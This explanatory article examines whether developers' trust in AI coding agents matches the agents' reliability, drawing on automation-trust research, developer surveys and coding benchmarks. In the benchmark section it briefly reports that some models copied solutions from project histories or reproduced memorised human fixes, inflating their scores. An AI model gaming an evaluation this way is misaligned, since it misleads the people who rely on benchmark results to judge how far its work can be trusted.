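# Does developers' trust in AI coding agents match how reliable the agents are?

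## What does it mean for trust to match reliability?

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands, often over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. Earlier programming assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a developer typed, so the developer saw each suggestion before it entered the program. An agent takes a request in ordinary language and may change a dozen files before anyone looks at them. The developer then has to decide how much of the result to check, which depends partly on how reliable they believe the agent is.

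Developers may overestimate an agent's reliability, underestimate it or judge it about right. Finding out which requires measuring what developers believe and how often agents do the work correctly, then comparing the two in a sensible way. Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers developed most of the terms for that comparison long before coding agents existed.

### From instruction to pull request

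Suppose an online shop's checkout rejects valid discount codes, and a developer asks an agent to fix the bug and make the failing tests pass. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats these steps until the work is complete. In this case, the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, find and read the relevant files, edit the code and run the tests again. A longer task can take dozens of actions, each depending on the result of the one before.

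Before the first edit, she can ask for a plan, which the agent proposes without changing the source files. During the work, she may see permission prompts, which let her approve a command or file change before the agent makes it. In Claude Code's manual mode, she sees a prompt before most edits, shell commands and network connections, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. She can also press Escape to stop the agent, or type a correction that takes effect before its next step. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so she can undo those edits, but she can't undo a change to a remote database this way.

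The settings determine how many of these decisions reach a person. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset in which Codex reads files, makes edits and runs commands inside the working folder without prompting, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode, where a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A developer who keeps the default may therefore approve no actions between giving an instruction and getting the finished change.

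Testing and review come next. The agent has probably run the project's tests, but she can run them herself or write a new one for the discount codes. She can also read the diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed. Since March 2026, Copilot has been able to work on a branch, a separate line of the code's history. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that a developer can read the full diff there before opening a pull request, a proposed code change that others can review before it enters the project. If the project requires approvals, hers does not count towards a Copilot pull request, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that another reviewer must approve it. By default, a person must also allow the project's automated workflows to run on the new code, because the workflows may have access to passwords and keys.

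How much trust an agent deserves depends partly on which of these checks happen. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch that fixes a failing test. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, it has to be correct and suit the surrounding code, and the developer can catch it if it doesn't. If the agent commits the same patch unreviewed, the main concern becomes how much damage a failure could do, because nobody will notice a subtle mistake until the software breaks in use. The same agent can therefore deserve enough trust for supervised work but not for unsupervised work. This argument is conceptual and has no data behind it, but it is hard to dispute.

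### Trust is a belief and reliance is an act

Trust here means what a person believes about how dependable an agent is. Reliance is whether the person accepts the agent's work unchecked, checks it or refuses it. This distinction comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, which describes trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs about a system and shapes the intention to use it. Factors such as workload, self-confidence or the effort of switching the automation on can keep a person from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust a controller completely but have no time to engage it.

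Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust much. For example, a developer facing a deadline may have to use a patch they doubt. So a survey finding that many developers distrust the accuracy of tools they use every day is not necessarily contradictory.

It also leaves open what those developers do, because a survey answer doesn't show whether someone read yesterday's diff. People's confidence in their own checking is also a poor guide to how they check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts, collected in mid-2025, from researchers who program. Each respondent described one task and how they had judged the AI's output, then rated their confidence in that judgement. The ratings had no reliable association with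 the checks people reported. They were more closely associated with respondents' confidence in the tool and in themselves. The checks were also self-reported, so confidence could be an even poorer guide to what respondents actually did.

Reliability is how often an agent does a given kind of task correctly, and how consistently it does so when someone repeats the task. Establishing it requires checking the agent's work. A survey of developers' trust can't replace that check, because the agents would fail just as often if every developer trusted them twice as much.

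Some software researchers have inferred trust from behaviour, treating a high rate of accepted suggestions as high trust. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) object to this in a critical review, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (journal version April 2026). Acceptance rates, they argue, also depend on time pressure, the task and the likely consequences of a mistake. They may even reflect trust in something other than the agent. A developer who thinks little of an agent can still accept its code because she expects the project's tests and reviewers to catch any problem. The review calls this shift "trust laundering". The harm from accepting bad code often comes later and falls on someone else, which gives the developer even less reason to reject it.

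The same review, by Baltes and colleagues, also examined how software engineering papers define trust. Of 2,670 papers published between 2022 and 2024 in five leading software engineering conferences and journals, 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one used an established model of trust, Lee and See's. In a parallel sample from information systems, a neighbouring discipline, 20 of the 24 research papers built on existing models. The search would have missed studies that used another word for trust, but the gap between the disciplines is too large for the search method to explain. Most of the papers also predate the wide use of agents.

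Studies are hard to compare when "trust" may mean a survey rating in one paper and a click in another. Newer work can be more careful. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests and stated that they did not regard their individual questions as validated measures of trust. Behavioural data are also useful, for instance in comparing how people respond to two designs of the same tool, but they need a name other than "trust".

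### Over-reliance and under-reliance

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways people get automation wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, often because of false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who must work with the result.

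Lee and See gave examples of both operator errors. Pilots trusted an autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. With a coding agent, over-reliance means accepting work that needed checking or refusal, while under-reliance means refusing or rechecking work that was fit to accept. Under-reliance is less noticeable, but a developer can lose hours rewriting sound code.

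Trust is calibrated when it is high where the agent is reliable and low where it isn't. Lee and See added two finer properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Someone who trusts a very good system barely more than a poor one has low resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

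Trust can also match reliability by luck. Baltes and colleagues report that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, which fits what the system can do, from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A developer who correctly guesses an agent's success rate has well-grounded but unjustified trust, and her guess may no longer be accurate after the next model release.

These ideas were developed for machines that did one job with fairly steady performance. A coding agent does many kinds of work, can give different answers to the same request, and changes whenever its maker updates the model. There is also little experimental evidence about professionals. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them had recruited novices. The concepts apply well enough to professional programmers, but it is much less clear whether their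 errors in reliance would be the same size as those in the studies.

### Eighty right out of a hundred

An agent produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are good and 20 are faulty. A developer correctly believes that the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, and accepts 80 outputs. She cannot tell good outputs from faulty ones, so she picks them at random. On average, she accepts 64 good outputs and 16 faulty ones, and rejects 16 good outputs and 4 faulty ones. She therefore makes an average of 32 wrong decisions, even though her estimate of the agent's reliability is accurate.

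She lacks discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from faulty ones. The table compares her with four other developers who are given the same 100 outputs.

| How the developer decides | Good, accepted | Faulty, accepted | Good, rejected | Faulty, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts 80 after a fairly good check | 74 | 6 | 6 | 14 |
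| Accepts 80 after a perfect check | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 20 |

Three of the five accept 80 outputs, so an acceptance rate would show no difference between them. A survey would also show no difference if all three estimated the agent's success rate at 80 per cent.

Accepting outputs at random never does better than the better of two simpler policies, accepting everything or refusing everything. Suppose each faulty output accepted causes a loss of *f* and each good output rejected causes a loss of *g*. The total loss is 20*f* for accepting everything, 80*g* for refusing everything, and 16*f* + 16*g* for accepting 80 at random. Accepting everything gives the smallest loss when *f* is less than 4*g*, and refusing everything does when *f* is more than 4*g*. The loss from random acceptance falls between the other two, and all three are equal when *f* is exactly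 4*g*. Knowing the agent's average reliability therefore helps a developer decide only whether to use its output unchecked for this kind of work. To accept some outputs and reject others, the developer needs a cue that distinguishes them, such as a failing test, a suspicious line in the diff, a type of task that often goes wrong, or perhaps a probability that the agent attaches to its own answer.

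Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a measurement. They compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. If the random accepter earns one point for each good output she accepts and each faulty one she rejects, she scores 68. A perfect checker who also accepts 80 scores 100, so the 32-point shortfall is all discrimination loss. The random accepter would have scored 80 by accepting everything. Many experiments have likewise found that people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone.

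Researchers define over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis count each time a person accepts incorrect advice, and by that count the developer over-relies 16 times and under-relies 16 times. Guo and colleagues use the overall rate of following the AI, and by their definition she does neither. The case-by-case definition suits code better because faults that reach users do so one change at a time. Guo and colleagues' framework also assumes that a person forms an answer before seeing the AI's, but a developer who delegates a task to an agent usually has no version of her own to compare.

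An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time may fail on the same 20 tasks out of 100 at every attempt, or it may fail on any task about one time in five. A developer can learn which tasks to keep for herself if the same ones fail every time. When any task can fail, the type of task doesn't help her predict errors, but running the agent twice and comparing the results may show her where to look for them.

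### Comparing across tasks, people and time

Trust can match reliability in several senses, so comparing average trust with average reliability is not enough. Across tasks, trust matches reliability if developers trust an agent more on the work it does well. Suppose the 80 successes consist of 48 out of 50 small fixes and 32 out of 50 larger changes, and the developer has time to check half of the outputs. If she picks them at random, about 10 faulty outputs go unchecked. If she checks all the larger changes, only 2 do. She could follow either policy while believing that the agent is right 80 per cent of the time, and only a study that recorded trust and success for each kind of task could distinguish the two.

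An average across developers can also hide individual errors. Suppose an agent is right 80 per cent of the time. If half of developers think it is always right and the other half think it is right 60 per cent of the time, their average estimate is correct even though every one of them is wrong. Studies therefore need to compare each developer's trust with the agent's accuracy for that developer, ideally on the same tasks, because an agent may be more reliable for someone who gives clear instructions or has a tidy project. People who trust automation more are not necessarily worse at noticing its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, against 18.7 per cent for low scorers. They thought it possible that trusting people adjust better to what a system can do, but said the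 idea needed further study.

Over time, trust matches reliability if it changes as the agent's reliability does. This is the hardest comparison to make fairly, because coding agents improved quickly through 2025 and 2026. Comparing a mid-2025 survey with a success rate from late 2026 could make developers look far too suspicious of tools that most of them had not yet used when they answered.

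## How far do developers say they trust coding agents?

Most of the evidence on developers' trust comes from large online surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs the best-known one every year. In 2025, more of its respondents distrusted AI tools than trusted them. In 2026, the company announced that 87 per cent had some level of trust in AI, up from 31 per cent the year before, but it had changed the question between the two surveys.

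### More distrust than trust in 2025

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked respondents how much they trusted the accuracy of AI tools' output in their development work. Of the 33,244 who answered, 33 per cent trusted it (3.1 per cent highly and 29.6 per cent somewhat) and 46 per cent distrusted it (19.6 per cent highly and 26.1 per cent somewhat). The other 22 per cent or so presumably chose a neutral answer, which the published table leaves out.

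The trust question covered all AI tools, including chatbots and autocomplete. Only 31 per cent of respondents used agents at work, and 14 per cent used them daily, so most of the answers can't reflect experience with agents. Many don't reflect experience with any AI tool, because more than a fifth of respondents did not use AI in development, and the number of answers shows that nearly all of them must have answered the question.

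The share of developers who say they trust AI is much lower when non-users are included. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of daily users trusted AI, against 30 per cent of weekly users. If those figures cover all respondents, about 12 per cent of the rest trusted it. Trust varied much less with professional experience, at 31 per cent among developers with ten or more years and 34 per cent among those with one to five.

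There are two other trust figures for 2025. *Mind the gap*, a summary of a Stack Overflow post from February 2026, gives 29 per cent, down 11 points from 2024. This is probably 29.6 per cent rounded down, and probably counts only people who "somewhat" trusted AI. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Stack Overflow's chief executive said that trust had fallen from about 40 per cent to about 30. He may have used the same measure.

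The 31 per cent that Stack Overflow now gives for 2025 is harder to trace. It matches the total for the most experienced developers and also the share of respondents who *distrusted* AI in 2024, as reported in Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies "trust gap" in AI development tools*. Neither would be the right number for the comparison, for which the published table supports 33 per cent.

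Trust was at 43 per cent in 2024, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) cautions that the 2025 survey added a neutral option, which redistributed the answers. That can't easily explain the whole change. In 2024, 31 per cent of respondents distrusted AI, so about a quarter had already given an answer other than trust or distrust. A neutral option should also have reduced both trust and distrust, yet distrust rose by 15 points. Developers on Stack Overflow probably did become more sceptical between the two surveys, but by how much is uncertain.

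### A different question in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how much respondents trusted output from "AI tools or AI agents". It dropped the word "accuracy" and replaced the earlier scale, which ran from high trust to high distrust, with a choice of conditions. The 14,304 answers were as follows.

| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
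| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow added up every answer that contained the words "I trust it" to reach 87 per cent in 2026, then called this a huge increase from 31 per cent in 2025. The comparison is unsound even with the 2025 figure corrected to 33, because the answer choices differed. A developer who reads every diff because the code is often only nearly right might well have said in 2025 that she somewhat distrusted the accuracy of AI output. In 2026, the answer that fits her best is that she trusts it when she can easily verify it, so she would move from the distrusting group to the trusting one even if her opinion stayed the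 same.

The new scale also has no answer that uses the word "distrust". The closest is not trusting AI "for most work tasks", which still allows for trusting it on some. Someone who would trust an agent only with a small script could choose either this answer, which Stack Overflow would count as no trust, or the one about low-risk tasks, which it would count as trust.

Respondents had to pick one answer, though several could be true of the same person. A developer may trust output that is easy to verify, use AI only for low-risk tasks and make important decisions herself. So the 16.3 per cent who chose low-risk tasks are only those who put that condition first. The 48 per cent who chose easily verifiable output were not answering about risk, though Stack Overflow describes them in its commentary as trusting AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks.

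Their answer is also ambiguous about trust, because it describes how they handle the output better than what they believe about it. A developer who checks everything has little need to believe that the agent is reliable, and someone who thinks it is wrong half the time could choose the same answer as someone who thinks it is wrong once in a hundred times. Apart from this group, 22.9 per cent trusted AI for many tasks, and less than a third of those included important decisions. The share who trust AI could therefore be reported as 87, 23 or 7 per cent, depending on which answers are counted as trust.

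A similar problem affects the 2025 survey, where 87 per cent agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of information from AI agents. Most people who use a fallible tool can truthfully say both that they are concerned about its accuracy and that they have some trust in it, so this figure and the 87 per cent with some trust in 2026 don't show a complete reversal.

Stack Overflow could have measured the change by putting the old question to a random half of its 2026 respondents. Because it did not, the closest thing to a repeated measure is a question about how favourably people view AI tools in their work. The favourable share rose from 60 to 62 per cent and the unfavourable share from 20 to 22. The share answering "very favorable" rose more, from 23 to 32 per cent, but the next option down had changed from "favorable" to "somewhat favorable", which may have led some people to choose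 the higher option. Favourability is different from trust, but trust is unlikely to have nearly tripled while the favourable share rose by two points. A smaller rise in trust is plausible, because more people were using AI every day and daily users had trusted it more than others did in 2025.

The respondents also changed. The survey had more than 49,000 responses in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, and the share of respondents who answered the trust question fell from about two-thirds to less than half. Our World in Data, which republishes some of the results, warns that they do not come from a random sample. Waters (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, which reach its most engaged users. The results could therefore overstate developers' scepticism, since those who are happy to ask an AI have less reason to visit the site. Stack Overflow's *The results of the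 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of people were visiting less for simple questions.

Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in reporting low trust, because it licenses its archive to AI companies and advertises it as a way to boost AI "performance and trust". That interest hardly explains why it also announced a huge increase in trust. Wanting a striking headline may be the more important bias in both years.

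### Familiar code and production systems

In 2026, Stack Overflow found that developers who used AI did so mainly to write code in areas they knew (67 per cent) and to debug (61 per cent). Only 20 per cent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. This seems to fit trust that varies with the task rather than general distrust, because familiar code is easier to check and a mistake in production does more harm. But the figures measure use rather than trust, and some developers don't work on production systems or aren't allowed to use AI on them.

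The 2025 survey found a similar pattern in people's plans. Stack Overflow reported that 76 per cent did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring, against 29 per cent for writing code. These percentages are too high because they count only people who ruled out AI for at least one task. Recalculated from the published counts, the figures are about 65 and 24 per cent of everyone who answered about each task. The gap is still about 40 points, much larger than the one between beginners and veterans on the general trust question.

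### What other surveys asked

Google's research programme DORA, which studies how technology teams work, surveyed nearly 5,000 professionals between 13 June and 21 July 2025 for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA asked them how much they had trusted the quality of AI-generated output at work over the previous three months, as published in its *Survey Questions*. The five answers ran from "not at all" to "a great deal", with "somewhat" in the middle. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever* reports that 24 per cent trusted the output a lot or a great deal and 30 per cent a little or not at all, which leaves 46 per cent who trusted it somewhat.

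DORA reported that 70 per cent of respondents had at least some trust in AI, in the same summer that Stack Overflow reported 33 per cent. The samples differed, and DORA's was not limited to developers, but the different answer scales probably explain much of the gap. A lukewarm respondent could choose a neutral answer in Stack Overflow's survey, whereas the middle answer in DORA's counted as trust. Someone who trusted AI "a little" on DORA's scale might have "somewhat distrusted" it on Stack Overflow's.

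The two surveys disagree about whether trust rose or fell before 2026. Distrust rose in Stack Overflow's survey, but in DORA's the share with little or no trust fell from 39.2 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, which suggests that trust rose. TechTarget (2025) also reports that the share of DORA respondents with some trust fell from 87.9 to 70 per cent, but the low-trust shares are a safer comparison. The 87.9 per cent must include some people with only "a little" trust, because it and the 39.2 per cent add up to more than 100, whereas the 70 per cent doesn't include them.

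Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 65 per cent of DORA respondents relied on AI at least a moderate amount, including 28 per cent who relied on it a lot or a great deal. The corresponding figures for trust were similar, at 70 and 24 per cent. DORA also found that individuals who relied on AI more tended to trust it more, so it later combined reliance and trust into one measure of AI adoption. That measure may be useful for studying adoption, but it would not identify people who relied heavily on a tool they didn't trust. DORA (2025) also found that barriers to trust included concerns about loss of skills, job displacement and malicious use. Some low trust ratings may therefore express worries that a perfectly accurate agent would not relieve.

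DORA's May 2026 report was about return on investment, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), and DORA's latest trust figures appear to be from 2025. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) has newer data on use. It reports that 90 per cent of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly in May to July 2026, and 68 per cent daily. The survey had more than 15,000 respondents, with regional quotas and weights to correct for familiarity with JetBrains products. It probably represents professionals worldwide better than Stack Overflow's sample, although JetBrains sells AI coding tools and benefits from the impression that everyone uses them. The report gives no figure for trust, which can't be inferred from high use.

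Sonar, whose products check code for faults, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers in October 2025. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 72 per cent of those who had tried AI coding tools used them every day, and respondents estimated that AI had generated or assisted with 42 per cent of their code. *AI Developer Sentiment 2026*, a post by the software vendor Exceeds AI, repeats the survey's best-known results: 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it.

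The 96 per cent who do not fully trust the code are weak evidence of distrust, because they would include a developer who believed that an agent was right 95 times out of 100, and few careful programmers fully trust even their own code. The 48 per cent who always check is a more worrying figure, but it leaves out people who nearly always check, and automated tests may catch some of what the others miss. According to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Sonar recruited partly from its own user community, whose members may care more than most developers about checking code. Sonar also sells products that address the "verification bottleneck" it describes.

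A year later, *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), an academic survey, reported that 89.8 per cent of respondents said they always or often verified AI-generated code. That is much higher than the earlier survey's figure, but the earlier figure counted only those who answered "always", so the two surveys may describe similar habits. Manual review was more common (78.1 per cent) than automated testing (46.0 per cent). Both surveys rely on self-reports.

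The academic survey also found that 44.5 per cent mostly or completely trusted AI-generated code without modification. If this figure and the one for regular checking cover the same respondents, at least a third of respondents mostly or completely trusted the code and still checked it regularly. Frequent checking is therefore poor evidence of distrust, since many developers also check code written by colleagues they trust.

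### Trust rises with use, but worry stays

The 2025 surveys came before what many developers regard as a turning point. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) date it to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and agents became reliable enough for mainstream use. They ran their own survey in August and September 2026 and kept 242 usable responses, 171 of them from people who used agents at least monthly. Unlike the large surveys, this one was designed to examine how attitudes relate to use.

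The trust index combined how strongly respondents agreed or disagreed with four statements: that AI tools made them more productive, that the tools were over-hyped (scored in reverse), that growing experience made them willing to hand over more work, and that they trusted the tools more than themselves for many tasks. A separate usage index combined how long respondents had used AI with how often they used agents, giving frequency twice the weight. The correlation between the two indexes was 0.58, so differences in use account for about a third of the variation in trust.

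This is a moderately strong relationship, but part of it comes from how the researchers built the index. They acknowledge that agreement with the items on productivity and on handing over more work rises with use almost by definition, since people rarely keep using a tool that doesn't help them. Only one of the four statements is about trust, and it asks whether developers trust the tool more than themselves. Agreement with it also rose with use, which is better evidence of a link between trust and use, although only 36 per cent of agent users agreed and 47 per cent disagreed. The statement sets a demanding standard, and someone with high but well-founded trust in an agent could reasonably disagree with it.

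Worry about becoming too reliant on AI did not change with use. Among agent users, 58 per cent were concerned about it and 30 per cent were not. Nor was there a strong trend in how much developers insisted that tools be highly reliable. Heavy users trusted agents more but did not report less concern about depending on them. This is weak evidence against the idea that familiarity makes developers complacent, because people can worry about a habit and still keep it. Ververs and his co-authors suspect that the answers reflect different views of where the profession is heading. If so, they may have little to do with how carefully developers check code.

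The survey also captured developers' views at only one point in time. Using agents may increase trust, as the researchers suggest, but people who already trust agents may use them more, and those who had bad experiences may have stopped. Following the same developers over several months would help to separate these explanations. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that earlier research also linked frequent use to greater trust, and that frequent users felt a greater threat to their jobs. The sample can't represent developers in general, since the researchers recruited by email and on LinkedIn, and 63 per cent of those who named a country worked in Germany.

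Developers' answers about how to divide work between people and agents may be the most informative. Among agent users, 84 per cent would leave throwaway prototypes mainly or entirely to the agent, and 78 per cent would do the same with mechanical clean-up of code. Only 6 per cent would leave the final decision that a change is ready to ship to the agent, while 86 per cent wanted that decision to be mainly or entirely a person's. They were evenly divided on who should review a change for gaps and risks. Non-users were more cautious about nearly every task, and only 40 per cent would leave mechanical clean-up to an agent, but they ranked the tasks in much the same order.

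### Is "developers distrust AI" a fair summary?

The evidence best fits conditional trust. Many developers are willing to use an agent's work when they can check it or when a mistake would do little harm, and they want a person to decide what ships. "Developers trust AI" is a poor summary because so few trust it with important decisions. "Developers don't trust AI" was a defensible, if loose, summary of Stack Overflow's 2025 respondents, many of whom had no experience with agents, but it describes developers in 2026 poorly. Most professionals now use agents every week, and only one in eight of Stack Overflow's respondents did not trust AI for most work tasks.

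None of these trust questions asked how often an agent gets a task right, so sensible-sounding answers don't establish that developers' trust is calibrated. A developer who expects an agent to succeed 95 per cent of the time and one who expects 60 per cent may both say that they trust it when they can verify the output, but at most one of them can be right about the same agent doing the same work. To tell these developers apart, a survey would have to name the agent and the kind of task, and ask how often they expect the agent to succeed.

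## How often do coding agents get the work right?

Published success rates for coding agents range from below 15 per cent to above 90. Differences between models explain some of that range, but much of it comes from what each study counts as success. An agent's patch can pass every test even though the project's maintainers would send it back. An agent can also fail at first and finish the job after a developer corrects it.

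### How tests score an agent

After OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, AI companies widely used it to show how well their models could program. It has 500 problems, each taken from a bug report or request that people had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, unless the agent has broken something else. The agent solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of problems it solves.

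An agent's score depends on the test setup as well as the model. The setup includes a scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and see the results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and limits on how much text a model could process. Epoch also deletes each project's later history so agents can't look up the human fix.

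### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI call the benchmark flawed

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4 per cent of these had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Most often, the tests required a detail that was missing from the description. In one case they imported a function called "get_annotation", so an agent that fixed the bug but chose another name failed. Other tests checked for work beyond what was described, such as fixes for three bugs when the description covered only one.

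The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which were ones that models often failed. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent.

Tests that reject good code make scores too low, but scores can also be too high if a model saw the answers in training. The problems and their solutions are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. By late April 2026 the top score had reached 93.9 per cent, according to a comment on Brian Lovin's website by a co-creator of SWE-bench. A model with that score fails only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. OpenAI's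 reviewers may have overestimated the difficulty of some of those problems, but having seen the answers probably helped the model.

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In a review, it also rated the risk of contamination as high, found that most of the problems would take a human engineer less than an hour, and doubted that the results carry over to private code.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. Some of the tests were too lax, so an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the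 benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### What maintainers would merge

Even good tests check only what someone thought to test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' decisions on the same patches to measure how much this matters.

METR recruited four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR appears to have added the other 31 to check whether good patches were failing the tests, which happened for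 only one of the 27 problems involved.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their projects' earlier decisions, about what is ready to merge. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so an agent with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent.

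METR's main finding, that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, already includes this allowance. Without it, METR's averages imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40 per cent of the test-passing patches. The agents passed the tests on about 56 per cent of all the problems they attempted, and maintainers would have merged their patches for about 21 per cent.

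The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and others were of poor quality, for instance verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. These errors are the most worrying, because a developer who relied on the tests would have believed that the bug was fixed. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests and more that maintainers rejected only for quality. Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved the quality.

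The agents had one attempt and could not revise their patches after feedback. Human contributors usually can, and the human patches in the comparison had already been reviewed and merged. METR therefore does not claim that the agents could not write mergeable code, and thinks that better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. That is plausible for verbose patches, but less so for patches that do not fix the bug, because someone has to notice the fault before they can give feedback on it.

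The gap between tests and maintainers appeared in all three projects, but it ranged from 18 percentage points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, where one person made every decision. It is therefore clearer that a gap exists than how large it is on average. METR also estimated that Sonnet 4.5 would fail half the time on tasks that take a human about 50 minutes, based on the tests, or about 8 minutes, based on the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

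### Results from late 2026

The newest model METR tested was more than a year old by December 2026. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, said that AI capabilities were doubling every three to six months, which would quickly close even a tenfold gap. Newer benchmarks can show how much agents have improved, and at least one is meant to apply a maintainer's standard.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they look after, and listed the criteria a good patch must meet. Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

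In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to make a program print all its warnings through a new function. When a warning ran over several lines, it used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was correct and would have passed a test, but the patch failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later changed the function.

When Cognition published the FrontierCode benchmark in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8 per cent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 per cent on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 per cent on it, GPT-6 Astra 42.8 and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3. On version 1.1, the same models scored 54.6, 53.3 and 47.5. Argon was 7 points behind Opus on version 1.1 and 19 behind on version 2.0, so agents that score similarly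 on easier work can differ a lot on harder work.

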